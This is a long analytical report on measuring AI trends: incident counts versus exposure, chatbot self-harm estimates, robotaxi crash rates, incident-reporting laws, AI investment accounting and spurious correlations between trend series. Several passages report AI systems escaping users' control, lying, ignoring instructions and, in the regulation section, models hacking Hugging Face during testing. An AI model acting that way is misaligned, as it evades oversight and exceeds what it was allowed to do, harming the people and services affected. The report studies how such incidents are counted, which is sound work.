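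A stable share is good evidence that incident reports have grown in line with AI news as a whole, but it is poor evidence about safety because AI news does not measure how much people use AI. An article about a chipmaker's stock price adds to the total without exposing anybody to harm. If a stock-market boom tripled the number of AI stories while harmful events doubled, the share of incidents would fall by a third. To learn whether AI is getting safer, an analyst has to divide the number of incidents by the amount of AI use.

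### Three causes of a higher count

Mengesha and colleagues separate a count into three factors:

recorded count = exposure × harm rate × chance of being recorded

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as the number of chatbot conversations or the miles driverless cars travel. The harm rate is the harm per unit of exposure, and people usually mean this rate when they ask whether AI is becoming more dangerous. The AIID's count rose by a factor of 1.55 between 2024 and 2025, and very different combinations of the three factors could have produced that increase.

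| What happened | Exposure | Harm rate | Chance of being recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| People used AI more | × 1.55 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Editors and journalists looked harder | unchanged | unchanged | × 1.55 |
| AI became more dangerous | × 1.2 | × 1.3 | unchanged |
| AI became safer but much more popular | × 3 | × 0.5 | unchanged |

The last row is plausible. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users in January 2025 and about 850 million in December, so its use grew much faster than the AIID's count. But chatbots cause only some of the harm in the AIID, and nobody has comparable figures for deepfake scams or facial recognition.

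The chance that an incident is recorded is hard to estimate because the incident must pass through six stages to enter a database. Somebody must notice the harm, recognise that an AI system contributed to it, and keep a record. The record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If half of the incidents that reached each stage passed it, one in 64 would enter the database. Raising that share from a half to three quarters at a single stage would then increase the count by 50%, close to the AIID's whole rise.

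Dramatic events in English-speaking countries enter incident datasets most easily. Mengesha and colleagues contrast them with a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. The model causes real harm, but no single victim has the resources to sue and no journalist writes about it.

Companies' own records suggest that the press misses many incidents. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cites a September 2026 Axios report of at least tens of thousands of security incidents involving AI agents at AI companies, most of them not known to have caused harm. The AIID's batch for May to July has 11 entries on agents and cybersecurity. The companies surely used a much broader definition, but a database that accepted their records would suddenly grow enormously even if AI systems were behaving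 the same as before.

News coverage can also briefly raise the chance that an incident is recorded. The Loss of Control Observatory collects reports of AI systems that escape users' control, lie or ignore instructions. It logged more than 300 in July 2026, almost double the number in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). In the same month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. AI systems may have misbehaved more often in July, but some of the increase could have come from people newly alert to the problem reporting more incidents.

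For AIM, the formula needs a fourth factor, the number of entries per event, because one event can produce several. A database can limit this problem by publishing how well other sources support each entry. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a site that tracks cyberattacks in which attackers used AI, lists 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. The site states that its counts "show what got noticed and written up". It also grades the evidence for each entry and rates 146 of its 289 entries as confirmed. Only 57 have two or more independent publishers. Users can therefore check whether the rise remains among the confirmed cases, which they can't do with the totals from AIM or the AIID.

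### Asking a narrower question

Mengesha and colleagues propose starting from a precise question instead of a total. Their format, SORT, specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. The analyst then asks how many of those events happened in that period among subjects with that opportunity.

The analyst estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available. Direct measurements, such as crash reports that companies must file, are the first choice, followed by estimates that combine several partial sources, and then expert judgment. If the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should give no estimate. News databases give a lower limit on harm, since the true number of events should be at least as high as the number recorded.

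The two trends together place the question in one of four categories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm rate falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the evidence is not enough to determine either trend, the question is unclassifiable. The categories describe only direction. Total harm can be large and growing under "mitigating" if use grows faster than the harm rate falls.

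### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues' main example is about conversations in which people in the United States tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. For 2024 and for 2025, they asked in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

The researchers first searched the two incident databases. AIM had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, a nearly tenfold increase in entries. Most were duplicates, reports about lawsuits, or general articles on the risks of chatbots. Removing the duplicates and general articles left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

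The AIID had fewer duplicates, but its entries covered very different numbers of cases. It had two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. When a language model estimated how many cases of harm each entry described, the total rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of that came from two entries about general patterns. One of them, OpenAI's own statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, was enough to multiply the estimated total thousands of times.

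Mengesha and colleagues could not answer the question from either database, because few harmful conversations reach the news. They instead started with ChatGPT's weekly users, the share of them in the United States (about 18%) and ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots. From these they estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that rate to every chatbot and estimated about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

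To estimate the harm, Mengesha and colleagues again used OpenAI's figures, from tests of how often its models gave undesired answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. They read the company's charts as showing a rate of about 60% for the default model until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They then multiplied the number of conversations each month by that month's rate.

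| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in AIM | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Individual cases among them | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Estimated relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share (harm rate) | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The number of harmful conversations rose, but the number of relevant conversations rose faster, so Mengesha and colleagues classified the trend as "mitigating", with medium confidence. In their simulation, the probability of "mitigating" was 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

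The example shows why AIM's 77 matches do not measure harm, but it is much less convincing as evidence that chatbots became safer. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by OpenAI's shares, so dividing harm by exposure gives back an average of those shares. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore restates OpenAI's claim that its newer models answer better. The user estimates affect the average only by setting each month's weight. The simulation leaves out this dependence because it draws harm and exposure independently, although Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm from exposure.

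OpenAI's claim may well be true, but the calculation based on it depends on several assumptions. The company tested its models on challenging conversations, and they may do better on ordinary ones, in which case 4 million is too high. It published nothing comparable for the models before GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, so the 60% for early that year is a guess. The calculation also assumes that other companies' chatbots improved at the same time and by the same amount. If those chatbots, with roughly 40% of use, did not improve at all in 2025 and use grew steadily through the year, the harmful share fell only to about 44%, and harmful conversations more than doubled to about 5.3 million.

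An average over all users can also hide a group for whom things got worse. Most of the suicides that drew wide attention involved teenagers, and many teenagers use companion apps designed to agree with the user. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest separate studies of teenagers and of those apps. To settle the main question, outsiders would need to sample real conversations from several companies and rate the answers themselves.

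Two of their other examples, on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, could not be classified. Attackers do not announce their attempts, so nobody knows how many failed. Exposure to voice-cloning fraud could be estimated only by counting everyone who might be a target, not the people criminals actually tried to deceive.

### Crashes per mile

Driverless cars are the main exception to this lack of data. In the United States, companies must report crashes involving these cars to the federal road-safety regulator, whether or not a newspaper covers them, and the companies know how far their cars have driven. An analyst can therefore calculate a crash rate.

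A count of crashes would mislead badly without the mileage. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, announced 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and more than 200 million in February 2026. Its cars drove about as far in those seven months as in all the years before, so even at a constant crash rate, its total number of crashes would have roughly doubled.

Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo's own analysis found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Waymo has an interest in the result, but outsiders can check more of it than they can of OpenAI's figures, because the regulator publishes the crash reports. The comparison with humans leaves more room for judgment because drivers do not report every minor crash to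 the police. Analysts have to add an estimate of the missing ones, and a higher estimate makes Waymo look better.

Even 270 million miles of driving is too little to compare rates of rare harms reliably. American drivers cause about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. One or two chance events could make a robotaxi service's death rate look far better or far worse than that of human drivers.

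A crash rate also leaves out failures that are not crashes. The AIID's batch for May to July 2026 has at least six entries about Waymo, and only one of their titles mentions an injury. Others involve a car that reportedly blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting and one that drove onto light-rail tracks. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis would need the rate to judge overall safety and the individual reports to learn what else can go wrong.

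### What companies must report

Laws that require companies to report incidents could do for other AI systems what crash reports have done for driverless cars. But current laws cover much less than that would require, and the public will see very little of what companies submit.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | What the public will see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities | No duty to publish |
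| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | No duty to publish |
| California, SB 53 | A few frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, some security breaches and loss of control, to the state's emergency office | A yearly summary without company names, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | A few frontier developers | Similar events, to the state | No duty to publish individual reports |

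The EU's rules are the broadest, but reports on high-risk systems will be delayed because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. The reports will also go to different authorities, and the Act does not require anyone to combine them. Mengesha and colleagues write that the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

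The American laws concern disasters. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would almost certainly fall outside SB 53, as would nearly everything in the AIID. The law also has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If Kaplan's statement of December 2026 is right, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year used less compute than that, so even a serious loss of control involving one of them might not be reportable. Because the law covers so few companies and such rare events, California's yearly summary may contain a handful of incidents or none. A count of zero would be expected, and would be almost no evidence about the amount of everyday harm.

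Neither the EU nor the two states require companies to report exposure, such as the number of users or conversations, alongside incidents. Readers would therefore lack this information even if a regulator published a full count. The first year of such a count would also not be directly comparable with earlier counts, because companies would be reporting events that had never reached the press.

The summer's hacking incidents are now testing how far the EU's rules extend. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents themselves. The AI Office judged the documents they volunteered insufficient and asked for more, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission could open formal investigations in December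 2026 or January 2027 and can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

Legal experts doubt that the AI Act applies to either incident, because both happened during testing and the Act exempts research. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption covers them, companies will have no duty under the Act to report similar escapes, and the public will hear of the next one only if the company or a victim discloses it.

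## What is counted as AI investment?

AI investment is hard to count because headlines use the word "investment" for several different things. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025 at a valuation of $300 billion, and in September it signed a $300 billion contract with the cloud company Oracle. The valuation was the implied price of the whole company, which nobody paid. The contract was a promise to pay Oracle over five years, starting in 2027. Only the $40 billion was new money for OpenAI.

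| Quantity | What it measures | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Venture funding | New money that investors put into a private company, usually for shares | AI Index, OECD, PitchBook, Crunchbase |
| Mergers and acquisitions | The price a buyer pays for more than half of a company | AI Index |
| Capital spending | What a company spends on lasting assets, such as data centres and chips | Accounts of listed companies |
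| Purchase commitments | Payments a company has promised under contracts for later years | Securities filings |
| Valuation | The latest price of one share times the number of shares | Funding announcements, stock exchanges |
| Revenue | What a company earns from customers in a given period | Epoch AI's company data, company accounts |

Valuations are the easiest of these to misread because they are so large. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May 2026 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*). It had just raised $65 billion, so the new investors bought a little under 7% of the company. The other $900 billion was the value of everyone else's shares at the same price. When Anthropic went public later that year, it was worth $1.28 trillion after its first day of trading, according to FutureSearch. Most of that increase came from a higher price for existing shares,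 which gave Anthropic no money to spend.

### How the AI Index builds its series

Stanford HAI's total of $581.7 billion for "corporate investment" in AI in 2025 combines four kinds of deal. Private investment came to $344.7 billion, mergers and acquisitions to $214.4 billion, and minority stakes and public offerings to the remaining $22.6 billion. More than a third of the total was the price of buying existing companies. If a developer raises money and uses it to buy a smaller AI company, the same money can be counted twice.

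The private investment series, which journalists quote most often, comes from Quid, a data-analysis company. Quid takes deals from the financial database Capital IQ and fills gaps from Crunchbase, as Stanford HAI explains in an appendix. It finds AI companies by searching their descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". This rule is easy to apply, but a software firm can meet it by adding one of these terms to its website. The number of newly funded AI companies rose by 71% in 2025, to 3,499, but a keyword search cannot distinguish new AI businesses from older businesses with new descriptions.

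The series includes only companies that have raised at least $1.5 million in total over about a decade. Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026) describes the threshold more loosely, as investment of more than $1.5 million, which sounds like a minimum for each deal. Suppose a start-up raises $1 million in 2024 and another $1 million in 2025. A minimum per deal would exclude both rounds, but under Stanford HAI's rule the second round takes the company over the threshold, so both count. The total for 2024 therefore rises a year later, even though no error has been corrected.

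Private investment includes loans as well as purchases of equity. It leaves out amounts that companies did not disclose. Quid found 5,505 deals in 2025, of which 324 had no disclosed amount. Stanford HAI's average of $66.5 million per deal matches the total divided by the other 5,181, so the undisclosed deals added nothing to the total. The total is about $21.5 billion too low if each undisclosed deal was worth that average, but only $1.6 billion too low if each was worth $5 million, the OECD's median for AI venture deals that year. The smaller shortfall is more likely, because companies have good reason to announce their largest rounds.

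Stanford HAI does not mention revisions in its account of the method, but readers can look for them by comparing editions. The 2025 edition counted 2,049 newly funded companies for 2024, a figure reproduced in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), and the growth rate in the 2026 edition implies the same number. Total corporate investment for 2024 changed only from $252.3 billion to $253.0 billion between editions. The US count is less consistent, with 1,073 newly funded companies in the 2025 edition but 1,098 implied by the 77.8% growth rate in the 2026 edition. These changes are too small to affect any conclusion, though a note explaining them would have taken little effort.

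### Two trackers with different trends

The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* puts the worldwide total for 2025 at $258.7 billion, a quarter less than Stanford HAI's figure for private investment. The gap is larger in some parts of the data, and in others the OECD's figure is the higher one.

| | Stanford HAI | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| World, 2021 | $145.4 billion | $257.3 billion |
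| World, 2023 | $104.3 billion | $123.6 billion |
| World, 2025 | $344.7 billion | $258.7 billion |
| United States, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $194 billion |
| China, 2025 | $12.4 billion | $13.9 billion |
| United Kingdom, 2025 | $5.9 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Generative AI companies, 2025 | $170.9 billion | $35.3 billion |

The OECD buys its data from Preqin, a company that tracks private investment. The OECD counts only venture capital, and its method note, *Preqin data*, excludes mergers and sales of existing shares between investors. Stanford HAI's series also covers private equity and debt. The OECD's narrower coverage should make its total lower than Stanford's, as it was in 2025, but in 2021 it was 77% higher.

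This is probably because the OECD has a broader test for what counts as an AI company. Its keywords include "computer vision", "predictive analytics" and "autonomous vehicles", and it also uses Preqin's own categories. A driverless-car company that never used the term "AI" could therefore count for the OECD but not for Stanford HAI. The OECD counts $147.4 billion of venture capital for mobility and autonomous vehicles between 2012 and 2022, more than for any other industry.

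As a result, a journalist could cite a reputable source for either an unprecedented boom in AI investment or a recovery. Private investment was 2.4 times as high in 2025 as in 2021 according to Stanford HAI, but had only just returned to its 2021 level according to the OECD.

In 2025 the whole gap between the OECD's and Stanford HAI's totals came from the United States. Outside the United States, the OECD's total was about $6 billion higher. Large American rounds that included debt or private equity would produce this pattern, but neither publisher lists enough deals to confirm it. A few deals can also change a country's total substantially. Three deals, together worth $6.7 billion, made up about half of the OECD's figure for the United Kingdom, where the two publishers' figures differ by $7.9 billion.

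The OECD's total for generative AI is hard to defend because it is smaller than OpenAI's $40 billion round alone. The OECD must have either put OpenAI in a different category or recorded only part of the round for 2025. It labels a company as generative AI based on terms such as "text generation" in the company's description, and a leading developer's description may include none of them.

### The United States and China

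In Stanford HAI's figures for 2025, American private investment in AI is 23 times China's. With the OECD's figures, the ratio is 14. Stanford HAI's growth rates imply a ratio of about 12 in 2024, so its ratio nearly doubled in a year. A few very large rounds strongly affect the ratio, since OpenAI's round was more than three times China's total.

The Chinese figure seems about right for private funding, and the comparison is misleading mainly because of what it leaves out. The OECD's figure is close to it, and early figures from PitchBook are lower still. According to GamesBeat's *Global VC deals grew in 2025, thanks to AI investments*, AI accounted for 17% of Asia's $76.3 billion of venture funding, which comes to about $13 billion for the whole continent.

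The largest known omission is China's government guidance funds. They invested an estimated $184 billion in AI companies over the 24 years to 2023, more than the $131.8 billion of private AI investment that Stanford HAI counts in China from 2013 to 2025. Nobody has published a matching estimate for 2025. If the funds continued at their average rate, they would add $7.7 billion to the $12.4 billion counted for 2025 and reduce the ratio from 23 to 14. If they had spent all the money in the last ten of those years and continued at that rate, the ratio would be about nine. Either adjustment may count some money twice, because Quid's data include stakes that governments bought, so the $12.4 billion may already include rounds that a guidance fund joined.

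In March 2025 China announced a $138 billion state fund for AI and other advanced technologies. The government expects to raise the money over 20 years, partly from private investors, so the fund averages about $7 billion a year across all these technologies.

Spending from companies' own profits is also missing, and it is large in both countries. In February 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba promised to spend about $53 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is nearly $18 billion a year, more than Stanford HAI's total for all Chinese private investment. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported capital spending of about $91 billion for 2025, about five times Alibaba's planned yearly amount. (Stanford HAI gives more than $150 billion for Google, probably by mistake. Its chart extends to 2026, so the text may include a forecast.) Two companies cannot establish a national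 ratio, but the comparison suggests that the American lead in total spending is large, though well below 23 to one.

The OECD has estimated how much venture figures can miss. Using an experimental method, its researchers put AI-related capital formation in the European Union, including internal corporate and public spending, at up to €294 billion in 2023. The OECD describes this as about 2.4 times that year's worldwide venture total of $123.6 billion, but that ratio appears to come from dividing euros by dollars. At the average exchange rate for 2023, the ratio is about 2.6.

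### Counting the same money twice

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer. The developer signs a contract to buy $10 billion of the chip maker's chips and then pays for them.

| Record | Amount |
|---|---|
| Funding round | $10 billion |
| Developer's purchase commitment | $10 billion |
| Developer's capital spending | $10 billion |
| Chip maker's revenue | $10 billion |
| Sum of the four records | $40 billion |
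| Money from outside the two companies | $0 |

All four records are accurate, but they total $40 billion, even though only $10 billion left the chip maker and came back. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chip maker has in effect spent $3 billion on shares priced at $10 billion. An analyst measuring how much computing equipment the developer bought should count $10 billion once, as capital spending, but an analyst measuring how much outside investors are willing to risk on AI should count none of it.

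Suppose a pension fund also invests $5 billion in the developer, which spends that on chips too. The sum of the records rises to $60 billion, and the outside money rises to $5 billion.

In a deal of this kind in April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, with $5 billion upfront and the rest dependent on milestones, according to inter.capital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. In return, Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud service, including its Trainium chips. A database that added the two sums would show $125 billion of AI investment. But Amazon's money would cover at most a quarter of the purchases. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors, so most of this demand is not circular, if Anthropic can pay.

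### Anthropic's accounts as a check

Outsiders can rarely compare their estimates with official accounts. They could for Anthropic in November 2026, when the company added third-quarter results to the prospectus for its stock market listing.

Before then, most figures for its revenue were run rates. A run rate is a projection of current revenue to a full year, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12 (Willison, 2026). Multiplying each quarter's revenue by four gives an annual figure that can be compared with run rates. The second- and third-quarter accounts below come from *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

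| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Revenue times four | Run rates known at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $19 billion | $9 billion at the end of 2025, $30 billion in early April |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $46 billion | $47 billion in May |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $68 billion | $65 billion at the end of July |

The run rates are fairly accurate. The leaked figures in Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), which put second-quarter revenue at more than $11.5 billion, were also close. But it is a serious mistake to treat $65 billion as Anthropic's 2026 revenue. The company's revenue was about $33 billion in the first nine months, so it would need nearly $32 billion in the last three to reach that total.

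Epoch AI records revenue as annualised run rates. Earlier in 2026 it fitted exponential trends to the revenue of the two leading companies, which was growing tenfold a year at Anthropic and 3.4-fold at OpenAI. The fitted trends crossed in August 2026 at about $43 billion, with a 90% interval for the date of February 2026 to April 2027. Anthropic was already ahead by mid-August. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) gives a combined $105 billion for that month, which leaves about $40 billion for OpenAI.

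The simple trend did better than more cautious forecasts. Epoch AI had also fitted a version in which Anthropic's growth slowed after July 2025, which matched the past data somewhat better but put the crossover in December. Anthropic had projected growth of fourfold or less for 2026, but its run rate grew sevenfold by July. One success is weak evidence for extrapolation in general, and Anthropic's quarterly growth has since fallen from 144% to 47%.

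The prospectus may also cause a break in Epoch AI's series. According to FutureSearch, Anthropic left the run rate for 31 October blank. If Epoch AI switches to quarterly revenue times four, its figures for a fast-growing company will be lower than a run rate from the quarter's last month, because they will average revenue over three months.

Anthropic's losses are also easy to misread. The company reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter but an operating loss of $567 million. Most of the difference came from notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as an expense.

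### What the $895 billion means

Outsiders' estimates of Anthropic's purchase commitments were much less accurate. By adding up three disclosed deals, inter.capital arrived at about $145 billion. The prospectus lists $895.4 billion, about six times as much, though some of the contracts may have been signed after inter.capital made its estimate.

The total is also far larger than what Anthropic spends now. FutureSearch reports that the company earned $1.70 for each dollar of compute in the third quarter, implying it spent about $10 billion on compute. This figure is rough, because FutureSearch also reports a profit margin of 11%, while the prospectus gives 15%. Still, $10 billion in one quarter is more than the $6.8 billion Epoch AI estimated for all of 2025.

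EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives the details needed to interpret the $895.4 billion total. Spending that much at $10 billion a quarter would take more than 22 years.

| Part of the commitments | Amount |
|---|---|
| Due in the 12 months after September 2026 | $69.8 billion |
| Due by the end of 2030, including those 12 months | $447.5 billion |
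| Due later, nearly all of it by 2045 | about $448 billion |
| Contracts that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions | $213.8 billion |
| Other expected compute payments, outside the total | $150–175 billion |

The figure for the next 12 months is the most useful for judging the pace of spending. It comes to about $17.5 billion a quarter, or 1.75 times the recent rate. Anthropic owes at least $276.2 billion of the total to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

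A week before the amended prospectus, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported a much lower figure from the original version. New contracts may explain part of the increase, but the November total also includes leases that had not yet started, so readers cannot treat the difference as one week's growth.

Cancellation terms can matter even more than dates. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time, a twelfth of the headline amount.

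### How to record a deal

A database should have separate fields for what the parties announced, what they committed to and what they have paid. The deal between Amazon and Anthropic would need two linked records.

| Field | Amazon's investment | Anthropic's purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Up to $25 billion, April 2026 | More than $100 billion over ten years, April 2026 |
| Committed | $5 billion upfront, with $20 billion dependent on milestones | At least $110.0 billion, November 2026 |
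| Paid | From later accounts | From later accounts |
| Investor or buyer | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Recipient | Anthropic | Amazon |

The $110.0 billion comes from the prospectus and may cover other contracts with Amazon. Compilers should leave a field blank if they have no figure for it, because copying the announced sum into the "paid" field would record a planned payment as one already made. They should also record cancellation rights and conditions.

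Each sum needs a date, and each contract also needs start and end dates. Otherwise OpenAI's agreement with Oracle would appear as $300 billion of spending in 2025, two years before the first payment is due.

Compilers should keep amounts in the original currency and record the exchange rate and price year of any conversion. Before adjusting for inflation, Stanford HAI's total for corporate AI investment grew fortyfold between 2013 and 2025. Our World in Data converts the same series to 2021 dollars using US consumer prices, which reduces the increase to about 29-fold. Consumer prices are a poor guide to the cost of chips, but they show what else the money could have bought.

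Finally, each record should name both parties and any stake one holds in the other, because the evidence for one company's obligations may lie in other companies' documents. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found a $6.8 billion deal with the cloud company CoreWeave in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's securities filings. They also traced a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, and the details are spread across four other companies' filings. A compiler who entered the debt, the chip purchase and Anthropic's lease payments as three unrelated investments would count the same chips three times.

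## When does a correlation between AI trends mislead?

Training compute, benchmark scores, recorded incidents and investment have all risen steeply over the past decade, so almost any two of them correlate strongly. Many of these correlations are spurious, meaning that they result from shared trends, how the measures were constructed or how the data were selected, rather than from a link between the things measured.

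### Shared trends

The statistician Udny Yule described the problem in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926). Between 1866 and 1911, the Church of England's share of marriages in England and Wales had a correlation of 0.95 with the death rate. Both fell over the period, but no one thought church weddings caused deaths. Yule then made artificial series from running totals of random numbers. When he compared short stretches of two unrelated series, the correlations varied widely instead of clustering around zero. When he took running totals of those series, which made them smoother, the most common correlations were close to +1 and −1.

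Statisticians now call a series of the first kind a random walk. Each value is the previous value plus a random step, so most of this year's value is carried over from last year. The usual significance test treats every year as new evidence, so it greatly overstates how much evidence there is.

In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (1974), Clive Granger and Paul Newbold generated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, each with 50 values, and tested whether one series in each pair explained the other. At the usual 5% level, about five pairs should have looked related by chance, but 77 did. When they used five unrelated random walks to explain a sixth, 96% of the results looked significant. Using the changes between successive values instead of the values themselves reduced false positives to between 2% and 10%. With the values themselves, the share of false positives approaches 100% as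 the random walks get longer.

### Incidents and training runs

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether larger training runs lead to more AI incidents. The eight years of figures below are invented, but they grow at roughly realistic rates.

| Year | Incidents | Growth | Largest training run (FLOP) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | | 1.0 × 10^23 | |
| 2 | 60 | × 1.50 | 5.0 × 10^23 | × 5 |
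| 3 | 72 | × 1.20 | 2.0 × 10^24 | × 4 |
| 4 | 90 | × 1.25 | 4.0 × 10^24 | × 2 |
| 5 | 135 | × 1.50 | 1.2 × 10^25 | × 3 |
| 6 | 150 | × 1.11 | 7.2 × 10^25 | × 6 |
| 7 | 240 | × 1.60 | 3.6 × 10^26 | × 5 |
| 8 | 360 | × 1.50 | 7.2 × 10^26 | × 2 |

Both series grow by multiplication, so the analyst takes logarithms. The correlation between the logarithms is 0.99, which would look impressive in a policy paper. The analyst then differences the series, replacing each value with its change since the previous year. The correlation between the yearly changes is −0.15. In year 6, compute had its fastest growth and incidents had their slowest.

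The correlation between yearly changes in the two trends is close to zero, but this is weak evidence that no link exists. With only seven yearly changes, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level. An analyst would need about 29 to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. The AI Incident Database opened in 2020, so it will not have that many years of its own records until about 2050. Larger models might also cause harm a year or two after training, when more people use them, and a comparison of same-year changes would miss that.

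Errors in the data distort correlations more after differencing. Even Epoch AI's most certain compute estimates can be off by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors in successive years are independent, recorded yearly growth would vary about twice as much as actual growth. A true correlation between growth and incidents would then shrink to less than half its size, because the analyst would mostly be comparing incidents with errors in Epoch's estimates.

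Differencing also discards evidence about levels, which matters if two series move together over the long run. Economists call two wandering series cointegrated if some weighted difference between them keeps returning to a stable level. The number of AI chips in use and the electricity they consume are probably cointegrated. Both can grow unpredictably, but each chip needs a certain amount of power, so neither can drift far from the other. To test for cointegration, an analyst fits a line relating the two series and checks whether the gaps between the data and the line tend to close. Eight yearly values are far too few for this test, so series with quarterly or monthly data, such as chip sales, are better candidates.

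### Data calculated from other data

Differencing cannot help if a dataset's compiler calculated one series from the other. Epoch AI, for example, infers some models' training compute from their benchmark scores. Suppose three developers each use 10^25 FLOP but differ in skill, and their models score 40%, 50% and 60%. Compute explains none of the differences in score. An analyst who infers compute from the scores might estimate 0.5, 1 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A chart of scores against those estimates would show a perfect relationship.

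Epoch AI advises excluding such entries, which users can do by filtering on the field "Training compute estimation method". A file that Epoch AI published with its study of capability trends is even safer, because the compute column is empty for Claude 3 Opus, a version of GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-4 Turbo, and the inferred figures appear only in the notes. Copying those figures into the empty cells would bring the problem back.

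Two series can also correlate because they share an ingredient. Karl Pearson showed in 1897 that dividing two unrelated quantities by the same third quantity produces ratios that correlate. When the denominator is unusually small, both ratios are unusually large. If *v* is each quantity's standard deviation as a share of its average, and the variation is small, then:

correlation between a/c and b/c ≈ v_c² / √((v_a² + v_c²) × (v_b² + v_c²))

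Two ratios that share a denominator can correlate even when the three underlying quantities are unrelated. Pearson gave the example of skeletons assembled from randomly chosen bones. If someone divided the length of each skeleton's thigh bone and shin bone by that of its upper arm bone, the two ratios would correlate even though the bones came from different people. The correlation is about 0.5 if all three quantities vary equally, and about 0.8 if the denominator varies twice as much as the other two.

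Some AI companies report weekly users and others report monthly users, which could create a misleading correlation between per-user figures. A monthly count is usually higher, so using it lowers both a company's revenue per user and its incidents per user, whatever its safety record. An analyst comparing companies might therefore find that those with more revenue per user also have more incidents per user.

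Two measures can also correlate because they are calculated from the same estimate. Epoch AI calculates the power a training run draws by multiplying the number of chips by the power per chip, then by allowances for other server parts and for cooling. Its hardware-based estimates of compute also use this chip count. If the count is double the true number, both figures double. A chart of power against compute would therefore look orderly even if many of the chip counts were wrong.

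### Models left out

Choosing which models to include in a dataset can also change a trend. In the invented data below, ten times as much compute adds exactly 10 points to the average score, and models at each compute level differ from that average by up to 15 points. The person compiling the dataset keeps only models that score at least 45.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Scores of all models | Scores kept |
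|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 15, 30, 45 | 45 |
| 10^24 | 25, 40, 55 | 55 |
| 10^25 | 35, 50, 65 | 50, 65 |
| 10^26 | 45, 60, 75 | 45, 60, 75 |

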